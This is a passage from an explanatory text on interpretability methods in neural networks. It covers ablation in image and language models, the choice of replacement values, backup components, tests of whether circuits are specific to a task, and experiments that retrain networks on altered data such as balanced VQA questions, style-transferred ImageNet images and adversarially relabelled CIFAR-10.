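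Zhou and colleagues point out that the two studies are compatible, because one measured average accuracy across classes and the other measured accuracy on single classes. But averaging does not fully explain the difference between the results. Morcos and colleagues also tested networks with only ten classes, where a 23-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, a drop that would be easy to notice.

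### Comparing units within one layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found another reason for the weak correlation. In the networks they studied, units in later layers were generally more selective than units in earlier ones, but later layers also contained more duplicates, so losing a unit there mattered less. Some invented numbers show what happens when we pool the layers:

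| Unit | Selectivity | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit a | 0.1 | 4 |
| Layer 1, unit b | 0.2 | 6 |
| Layer 2, unit c | 0.6 | 1 |
| Layer 2, unit d | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, the more selective ones seem to matter less. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues trained 35 to 50 networks for each setting, on three sets of small images. They measured selectivity slightly differently and disabled units in order of their scores, first across the whole network and then one layer at a time. They confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance across the whole network. Within a layer it was generally a useful guide, but only when the units replaced negative sums with zero. The relationship was weak for another common type of unit and after training with batch normalisation,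 which rescales each unit's activity.

This probably does not settle the question for convolutional networks, which Amjad and colleagues did not test. When Morcos and colleagues analysed their networks layer by layer, they found that the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and that the later layers showed no relationship. Those networks used batch normalisation, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

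Amjad and colleagues also describe a case that no score for single units can capture. Two units are each on or off, and the correct class depends on whether exactly one is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it.

### Zero or the average

A disabled unit needs a replacement value, just as a covered region does. An average may seem the more neutral choice, because zero can be an unusual value for a unit. Morcos and colleagues nevertheless found that fixing feature maps at their average did clearly more damage than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that many units are silent for most images. Zero is then a familiar value for the layers that follow, while the average is a faint activity that rarely occurs. Amjad and colleagues mostly used zero as well, but in a few of their networks the average was slightly less harmful. (The choice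 matters even more in language models, which the next section covers.)

Recent work on models that answer questions about images uses a different average. In *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), the component is the set of tokens that represent one object in the picture. At a chosen layer, the procedure replaces each of these with the average of all the image tokens at that layer and records how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls:

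Δ = log p(answer, intact) − log p(answer, object replaced)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, Δ is about 1.39. The study repeats this at every layer and uses the largest Δ to measure how much the model depends on seeing the object.

An average from the same picture keeps information about the whole scene, so the fall should reflect the loss of the object. But an average of tokens for grass, sky and a dog may not resemble any real token, so the replacement could still be out of distribution. Taking the largest of many values also inflates the measure when the values are noisy. As with Zhou and colleagues' worst-hit classes, a control would help, such as replacing an equal number of tokens unrelated to the question.

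### Testing every unit in a small network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network small enough to examine completely. It read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. Disabling them one at a time had very different effects:

| Disabled unit | Overall drop | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
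| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | Accuracy on 5 rises by 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 points | The damage falls mostly on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |

Unit 19 is the easiest to describe because it seems to serve a single digit, but unit 12 is far more important. This fits Morcos and colleagues' warning against focusing on the units that are easiest to interpret.

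Meyes and colleagues suggest that training gave up accuracy on a few fives to get many other digits right, and that disabling unit 3 reversed this. But the damaged network may simply answer "5" too often, which would make it get more fives right while mislabeling many other digits. Accuracy by class can't distinguish these explanations, but a table of which digits the network confuses would.

They also disabled units in pairs. Disabling one pair made the network misread more than half of the sixes it could still read after losing either unit alone. Testing units one by one can therefore miss duplicates, just as a sliding patch can.

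In a much larger network, VGG-19, they disabled a quarter of the filters in one of its two most sensitive layers and resumed training. One pass through the training images brought top-5 accuracy back to within a point of its original value. After several rounds of removal and training, with about 80% of the layer's filters gone, top-5 accuracy was still less than four points below its original value. Retraining had largely compensated for the loss of most of the filters, even though the network's accuracy had originally depended on them.

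### What lesions can show

As Meyes and colleagues explain, ablation comes from neuroscience. Researchers damage brain tissue, see which abilities decline, and infer what the tissue was for. Networks seem ideal for the method, since we can damage any part precisely, undo the damage, and repeat the test on as many inputs as we like.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the same reasoning on a machine that engineers already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

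Nearly half of the transistors made no difference to any of the games, and nearly half stopped all three. The rest stopped only one or two. Some were necessary for Donkey Kong alone, although no transistor is specific to that game. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and a game fails if it needs a circuit that the damage has broken. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation and could test every part, so neither noise nor missing data can explain such a mistake.

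Their result shows that a part does not necessarily do X just because the network cannot do X without it. From ablation alone, we cannot tell whether the bed unit detects beds or any large pale rectangle, which might happen to matter most for youth hostels and bedrooms. A part that is necessary for one set of tasks may also matter differently for another set. If removing a part changes nothing, the network may still use it, because a duplicate or the remaining parts can make up for the loss.

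Removing a part can still show that an output depended on it, for the inputs tested and the replacement value used. That is enough to decide which units we can safely delete to make a network smaller, and to test an idea that came from elsewhere. For example, someone who suspects that a circuit adds numbers can predict which programs will fail without it, including programs nobody has tried yet. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues looked at the images that activated a unit most strongly, then compared them with the classes the network recognized less well after the unit was removed.

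### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists have a stricter standard for claiming that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Suppose damage to one area impairs speech but not understanding. Speech might depend on that area, or speaking might simply be harder, so that any damage affects it first. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who speaks fluently but understands little makes the second explanation unlikely, since understanding cannot be both easier and harder than speaking. This pattern is a double dissociation:

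| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove part A | Fails | Works |
| Remove part B | Works | Fails |

The bed and waterfall units come close to this pattern. Removing the bed unit mainly hurts recognition of youth hostels and bedrooms, while removing the waterfall unit mainly hurts recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Bedrooms are therefore not just a class that suffers whichever unit is removed.

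It would go too far to conclude that A belongs only to task 1 and B only to task 2. Suppose that a network succeeds at a task when its score is above 1.5, and that A and B contribute to both tasks:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Without A | 1, fails | 2, works |
| Without B | 2, works | 1, fails |

This is a perfect double dissociation, although neither part is specialised for one task. Recording scores rather than only success or failure would reveal the overlap, because removing either part lowers both scores. Scores would not have helped with the microprocessor. Two transistors whose removal stops different games also form a double dissociation, but both may belong to circuits that do general arithmetic. To find out, a researcher has to trace what each circuit receives and what the rest of the chip does with its output.

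## Removing components from language models

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each part of the model adds its result to a running total that is passed to later parts, so a researcher can remove one part, run the rest, and trace how the later parts respond.

### A running vector that every part adds to

Nearly all language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both read the running vector x and add their output to it:

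x ← x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + … + headₙ(x)

x ← x + feedforward(x)

Removing a part takes only one term out of the sum, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right size, as in the residual networks that Veit and colleagues studied. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, note that setting a component's output to zero is therefore the same as deleting it. Setting the output to an average replaces the component with a fixed vector.

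After the last layer, the model divides the running vector by a number s, which keeps its size in check, and compares it with a learned vector w for each token in the vocabulary:

logit(token) = w(token) · x / s

Since x is a sum, the logit is a sum too. If we hold s fixed, we can work out how much each head or feed-forward block adds directly to the logit of any token.

### Five replacement values

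Many of the experiments use a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), in which the model has to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. For example, the right answer after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

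To ablate a component, we have to choose what it outputs instead. Let A(x) be the component's normal output on text x, M(x) the model's normal prediction, and M(x, a) its prediction when we set the component's output to a. The common choices are:

| Replacement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 |
| Mean | a = average of A(x′) over all texts x′ in a data set |
| Random input | a = A(x′), for a text x′ drawn at random from the data set |
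| Matched input | a = A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one thing changed |
| Optimal constant | a = the value that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the data set |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last one. The loss L measures how far the altered prediction is from the normal one. If p(t) and q(t) are the normal and altered probabilities of token t, then

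L = Σ p(t) · ln[p(t)/q(t)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two predictions are identical.

Replacing a component's output with its mean removes whatever varies across the data set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of data set matters. Every sentence in the name task repeats one of the two names, so an average over these sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. They also tried replacing outputs with zero, but the results were noisy. They suggest that later components may rely on the usual average of a head's output, so replacing it with zero disrupts them.

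Using a matched input comes closest to Lipton's ideal of two cases that differ in one respect. Researchers run the model on the original text and the matched one, copy one component's output from the matched run into the original run, and see how the prediction changes. This is the most common form of activation patching. If the matched text swaps Mary and John, the experiment measures how much the component contributes to the answer being "Mary" rather than "John".

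Suitable pairs of texts are hard to find. For sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", researchers change the first year to one ending in 01, so that any later ending is possible. Li and Janson note that every task needs its own such trick, and that some tasks may not have one. The matched text also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement may still contain useful information about it.

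### Deleting information and inserting false information

An ablation can reduce performance in two ways. It deletes the information about the text that the component would have passed to the rest of the model, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". The later layers may then process the text as if it were a different text, or they may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

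A made-up example separates the two effects. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 6 when the right name is Mary and 4 when it is John, and each name is right half the time. Later layers compute Mary's logit lead over John as 2 × (output − 5). The lead is 2 when Mary is right and −2 when John is, so the right name gets a probability of 0.88 in either case.

| Replacement | Head's output | Probability of the right name | Average loss |
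|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | Almost 0 for Mary, almost 1 for John | 4.6 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Random input | 6 or 4, at random | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Matched input, names swapped | 4 or 6 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| Optimal constant | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Without the head's information, the model can do no better than give each name a probability of one half. This raises the loss by 0.33, and any further increase comes from false information. With a random input, the head's output indicates the wrong name half the time. Swapping the names makes it wrong every time, which helps show what information the head carries but exaggerates how much worse the model does without it. Replacing the output with zero increases the loss most here because zero is far below any value the head normally produces, and it affects the later layers like overwhelming evidence for John.

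This example is symmetrical, so the mean equals the optimal constant. In a real model, the average of two very different outputs may be a vector that later layers handle badly. Li and Janson therefore start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling.

They also prove that no replacement chosen without looking at the text can achieve a lower average loss than the optimal constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs a. If we draw a at random, the expected loss is an average of values of g, so it cannot be lower than the minimum of g, which is the optimal constant's loss. A constant contains no information about the text, so any additional loss from using another replacement must come from false information.

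### How much the choice changes the result

Li and Janson measured this for all 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task. They made the matched inputs by replacing the names with random ones.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% |
| Random input | 0.0559 | 18% |
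| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% |
| Matched input | 0.0296 | 89% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

By their argument, false information accounts for about 89% of the loss from zeroing a typical component. The choice of replacement also affects which components seem important. The ranking from optimal constants had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched inputs, compared with 0.59 for the ranking from zeroing.

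Optimal constants have weaknesses too. Li and Janson acknowledge that some components may have no neutral value, because every possible output carries information to the later layers. Tuning the constants might also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The risk grows as more components are removed, since each adds another set of numbers to tune.

Setting a component's output to zero is generally thought to do more damage in language models than setting it to its mean, and these results support that view. The opposite was true in the image networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, perhaps because many of the units were usually inactive.

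Replacing units' values with zero or with their mean can also have similar effects in language models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) disabled a random half of the units inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% when they used the mean and to 48% when they used zero. Most of these units have values centred on zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same.

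Accuracy was much lower, between 18% and 27%, when the replacement values came from other inputs. Pochinkov and colleagues used random characters, random tokens or machine-written text as those inputs, so the replacements probably inserted a lot of false information.

### When later parts make up for the loss

Even a perfect replacement value can give a misleading result if another component reacts to the removal. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a later head contributes nothing as long as the earlier one is working:

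| | Earlier head | Later head | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Earlier head removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Earlier head removed, later head held at its normal output | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When we remove the earlier head, the later one supplies 2, so the logit falls by only 1. Researchers call this drop the earlier head's total effect. Its direct effect is 3, which we can measure by removing it while holding the later head at its normal output. Removing only the later head changes nothing, so testing the heads one at a time would make both look unimportant.

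Wang and colleagues found heads like this in GPT-2 small. They measured heads' direct effects on the prediction with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. Three heads in the last few layers, which they called name movers, contributed strongly to the right answer. These heads attended mostly to the right name and copied it. In a separate test of copying, the name they were given was among their five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they knocked out the name movers, other heads that normally did little to move the name began to move it, and they called these backup name movers.

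McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it unfinished factual sentences, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. For the direct effect, they calculated how much the layer's output added to the logit of the most probable token. For the total effect, they replaced that output with values from 15 other prompts and ran the rest of the model.

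They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a layer might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, removing all the heads in one layer made the heads in a later layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

Some feed-forward blocks also helped compensate. They normally lowered the logit that the attention layer raised, and they lowered it less once that layer was removed. If an attention layer adds 3 to the logit and a feed-forward block then subtracts 1, removing the attention layer may also remove the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3.

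McGrath and colleagues rule out dropout, the training method that randomly switches units off, as the reason their model can cope with missing parts, because the model was trained without it.

These results are relevant to the concern about optimal constants. Li and Janson doubt that a model would have many unused mechanisms for a complex task, because such mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers suggest that at least some exist, and that any kind of ablation can activate them.

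A small total effect therefore shows only that the model can work without a component. The direct effect has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everything a component does through later ones. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small matter because they stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and measuring only direct effects would miss this.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components that researchers claim performs a particular task. Definitions vary, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) requires the set to be minimal. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads for the name task. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

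Ablation provides two basic tests of such a claim:

- To test whether the circuit is sufficient, ablate everything outside it and check that the model can still do the task.
- To test whether it is necessary, ablate the circuit and check that the model fails.

When Wang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit, they removed the other attention heads but left all the feed-forward blocks in place. The model still did well when they removed any one of these blocks except the first, but it failed when they removed all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer. The 26 heads therefore need the feed-forward blocks to perform the task.

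Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete. A circuit without the backup heads may do the task well and still be incomplete. If we knock out the name movers in both that circuit and the full model, the backups can take over only in the full model. The circuit they found, which includes the backups, did better than a simpler one but failed the most demanding completeness tests.

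The replacement value can also affect whether a circuit looks good. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits no larger than the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. When they replaced the removed components' values with means, or with values from random or matched inputs, the best circuits had a loss 84–85% lower than the handmade one. When they used optimal constants, the best circuit's loss was only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older methods had made the handmade circuit look worse by inserting false information elsewhere. That is plausible, although tuned constants could also help a mediocre circuit more than a good one.

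A more practical test of sufficiency is to delete the rest of the model permanently. García-Carrasco and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small on three tasks, including the name task. Their algorithm works backwards from the last layer, ablates each component in turn, and deletes it if the predictions for the task barely change. It removed up to 83% of the model's weights. A small part of a model can therefore be enough for one task, but it is not necessarily the part the full model relied on.

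### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Even when a circuit passes both tests, we may learn little from it about its task. A component that the model needs for everything it does will be necessary for both addition and grammar, just as many transistors in the simulated microprocessor were necessary for all three games. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same components matter from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that removing them hurts performance on their own task more than on others.

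They studied five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task and model, they built a circuit as follows:

1. Take 1,000 examples and pair each with a matched input that has a different answer.
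2. Score every component on every example. The score estimates how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if the component's output came from the matched input.
3. For each example, keep the 10% of components with the highest scores.
4. Put a component in the task's circuit if it appears in at least half of these sets.

Running the model separately for every component would take too long, so they estimated the scores from gradients. Their main method, EAP-IG, takes the difference between a component's outputs on the two inputs and multiplies it by the average gradient at five points between those inputs. A second method, RelP, changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the layers. They did everything once with whole heads and feed-forward blocks as the components, and once with the individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks.

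They then calculated three numbers. Reuse is the average share of an example's own set that belongs to the task's circuit. For the other two, they set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples:

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits

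If accuracy falls from 100% to 90% without the control set and to 40% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. If removing the other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy to 45% on average, the specificity gap is 60 − 55 = 5 points.

They later repeated the ablations with the mean instead of zero, averaging each component's output over the matched inputs of the task they were testing:

| Components | Reuse (median) | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean |
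|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 89% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 4% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits of whole heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific, since removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits of neurons were specific, but they covered only a small part of what mattered in each example, so they were not consistent.

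The rerun with the mean makes it unlikely that using zero as the replacement value caused this pattern. For heads and blocks, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP, and the specificity gaps were somewhat larger with the mean.

However, some of the necessity measured for whole components may come from removing feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these blocks, and with EAP-IG the top 10% of components for an example included 20 to 24 of them on average. Removing that many would probably ruin almost any task, as it did in GPT-2 small. The control is also weaker than intended, because Li and Subramani wanted each random set to contain as many heads and blocks as the circuit, but too few blocks remain outside these circuits to do that.

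RelP's circuits contained fewer blocks, but they were barely more necessary than random sets. So the study gives good reason to distrust large circuits produced automatically by these methods. It provides less evidence about small handmade circuits of attention heads, such as the one for the name task.

The choice of method also affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, which makes it hard to call either one "the circuit" for that task.

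Addition was nevertheless the clearest case of a task-specific mechanism. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in addition's circuit that were not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do work that every task needs. If so, the overlap reflects how the model works rather than a failure of the method. Larger models might divide the work differently, and none of the six tasks required a multi-step answer.

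Neurons may be the wrong unit, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Li and Subramani therefore tried features, patterns of activity that a second network learns to extract from the model. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of features were about a tenth the size of circuits of neurons and equally specific. Average reuse rose from 9% to 17%, still far below the 91–100% for heads and blocks.

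The name task shows that a circuit limited to features the examples share can miss features that matter in individual examples. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left the model's accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani removed the top 10% of features for each sentence separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent sentence structure, while the features that pick out the right name differ from one sentence to the next.

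## Training the same network on different data

Removing a component can show that a network's answer depended on it, but not why the network came to work that way. The network may have learned this dependence from its training examples, or its design may have made the dependence likely. To find out what the data contributed, researchers change the data and train the network again.

### Setting up the comparison

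In the ideal version, a researcher does the following:

1. Fix the network's design and the training procedure A, including the number and size of the training steps.
2. Prepare two versions of the data, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one property.
3. Train several networks on each version, using a different seed each time.
4. Test all the networks on the same inputs and record a measure m of the behaviour in question, such as accuracy.
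5. Compare the averages over the seeds s:

effect = average of m(A(D₁, s)) − average of m(A(D₂, s))

The first step can involve a choice. If D₂ has twice as many examples as D₁, a researcher can give both networks the same number of training steps or the same number of passes through their data, but not both. The fourth step is easy to overlook, but if the test inputs change along with the training data, a drop in accuracy may only mean that the new test is harder.

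### Why one run of each is not enough

Suppose we train five networks on each version of the data and get these accuracies, in per cent:

| Data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 71 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| D₂ | 68 | 69 | 71 | 67 | 70 | 69 |

The averages differ by 3 points. In each row, the squared distances from the average add up to 10, so the variance is 10/4 = 2.5, and the standard error of the difference is

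√(2.5/5 + 2.5/5) = 1

The difference is three times its standard error, which would be unusual if the change in data had no effect. Its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 5.3 points.

If we had trained only one network on each dataset, we could have drawn any of 25 pairs from this table. One pair (70 and 71) puts D₂ ahead, two are ties, and three show a gap of 6 or 7 points. Testing the two networks on more images would measure those networks more precisely, but it would not show how much the result depends on the seed.

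If the runs in each column share a seed, we can subtract column by column. The differences are 3, 4, 1, 3 and 4, and the standard error falls to about 0.55. Subtracting this way helps only when a seed that does well on one version tends to do well on the other, which may not happen because the networks see different examples from the first step.

### Questions with two answers

As an example of altering training data, Mueller and colleagues cite a study of visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a photograph. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, suspected that networks were doing well on this task without making much use of the photographs. In the standard data set, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87%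 of the time, because the people who wrote the questions could see the photographs and rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, that wasn't there.

Goyal and colleagues collected a second photograph for each question so that the answer would depend on the photograph. They showed paid workers the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A network that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

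The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9%, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

Goyal and colleagues then trained three existing networks, and a fourth that received only the question, on different versions of the data. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

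| Network | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained on balanced (same size), tested on balanced | Trained on balanced (full size), tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Deeper LSTM | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The first two columns of results differ only in the test. The three networks that saw the photographs lost 6 to 7 points, about as much as the one that didn't. This suggests that these three had relied heavily on the wording of the questions. However, the balanced test also contains pairs of photographs that are hard to tell apart, which may account for some of the loss.

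The comparison between the second and third columns is cleaner, because both use the same test and training sets of about the same size. The networks that saw photographs gained between 1.6 and 1.9 points, while the question-only network gained 0.1. The improvement therefore depended on the photographs, as we would expect if training on the original data had led the networks to make little use of them. Goyal and colleagues report only one accuracy per combination and don't show how much it varies between random seeds, but three different networks gained similar amounts.

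The full balanced set is nearly twice as large and added another 2 to 3 points. Without the smaller set, we might have credited balancing with all of MCB's 4.9-point gain, but 3.1 of those points came only with the extra data. The smaller set is still an imperfect control. If it keeps the pairs together, it has only about half as many different questions as the original set, which could hide some of the benefit of balancing.

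The improvement was also uneven. With the same amount of data, MCB gained 4.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 3.1 on questions about numbers, but lost half a point on all the others. Goyal and colleagues also found that training HieCoAtt on balanced data raised the share of pairs in which it answered correctly for both photographs from 13.5% to 17.7%. The retrained network gave the same answer to both photographs in 49% of pairs, down from 60%, so it still missed many differences that should have changed its answer.

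### Texture or shape

A photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a correct label doesn't tell us which of these a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the textures of another. They made 1,280 test images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant, and counted how often the answer matched the shape:

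shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The comparison excludes images whose shape and texture belong to the same class, as well as answers that match neither. Of the remaining answers, 96% of those from people matched the shape, compared with 22% of those from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the training data caused the preference for texture by converting every ImageNet photograph to the style of a randomly chosen painting. The brushstrokes carry no information about the class, but the outline of the object mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%. The test images were made with a different style-transfer algorithm, so the network could not benefit just from having trained on the same algorithm's output.

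They also checked that repainting had removed the useful textures. They used a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide and cannot relate distant parts of an object. Its top-5 accuracy was 70% when they trained and tested it on ordinary photographs, but 10% when they used repainted ones for both. The standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93% to 79%. Small patches were therefore no longer enough to recognise the object, but larger parts still were.

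Both the training data and the network's design affect the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that it comes from the ImageNet data rather than the design, and their experiment shows that changing the data can reverse it. But when trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, AlexNet had a shape share of 43% and VGG-16 only 17%. The preference is also not unique to ImageNet, since a network trained on Open Images, another large collection, had a similar one.

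The two versions of ResNet-50 also differed in how much training they had. According to the appendix, the one trained on repainted images started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results. This earlier training is unlikely to explain the jump from 22% to 81%, since ordinary training had produced the preference for texture. But it makes it less surprising that the network still reached 83% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs.

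The paper's full title also claims that a stronger preference for shape improves robustness. The evidence for this is more mixed. One test measures errors on photographs spoiled by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog:

| Training data | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 77.3 |
| Both together | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary again | 73.8 |

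Training on repainted images alone greatly increased the use of shape but did not reduce the average error. That network did better than the ordinary network on noise but worse on three of the four kinds of blur. In a separate set of tests, however, it beat the ordinary network on almost every distortion. Training on both sets reduced the error, but the combined set has twice as many images and a much greater variety of styles. The extra variety could have helped even if the network's use of shape had stayed the same. Separating these explanations would take a training set that adds new styles without making shape more useful.

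### Learning from labels that look wrong

An image classifier can change its answer after a change to the pixels that is too small for people to notice, as a later section describes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that such changes often work by altering faint patterns that really do help distinguish the classes. If they are right, a network should be able to learn to classify ordinary photographs from those patterns alone. They tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

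1. Train a network on the original photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a new class, such as "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly so that the network classifies the photograph as a cat, and label it "cat". People still see a dog.
4. Do the same with the other training photographs, then train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

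In one version, they chose the new class at random for each photograph. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every class received the label of the next class on a list. They also built control sets by making the pixel changes with a robust network, one trained to resist such small changes. The changes should then contain much less of the faint patterns. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was:

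| Network used to change the pixels | Random new labels | Fixed new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Robust (control) | 25.2% | 5.8% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The control sets went through the same procedure, with labels that looked just as wrong, but networks trained on them did far worse. The useful information must therefore have been in the changes that Ilyas and colleagues made with the ordinary network.

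Accuracy is lower with fixed labels, but the result is more convincing. If every dog in the training data has the label "cat", a network that learns what people see will call dogs cats and get almost every unaltered photograph wrong. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. For the network trained on the control set, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so it mostly learned what people would see.

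When the labels are random, a dog altered so that the network classifies it as a cat may also become very slightly more cat-like in ways people could in principle recognise. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested for this leakage with a simple classifier that could use only ten patterns, chosen because small changes cannot easily overturn them. Trained on the random-label data, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, so leakage can account for some of the original accuracy. Trained on the fixed-label data, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that this concern was one of the main reasons for including the fixed-label version.

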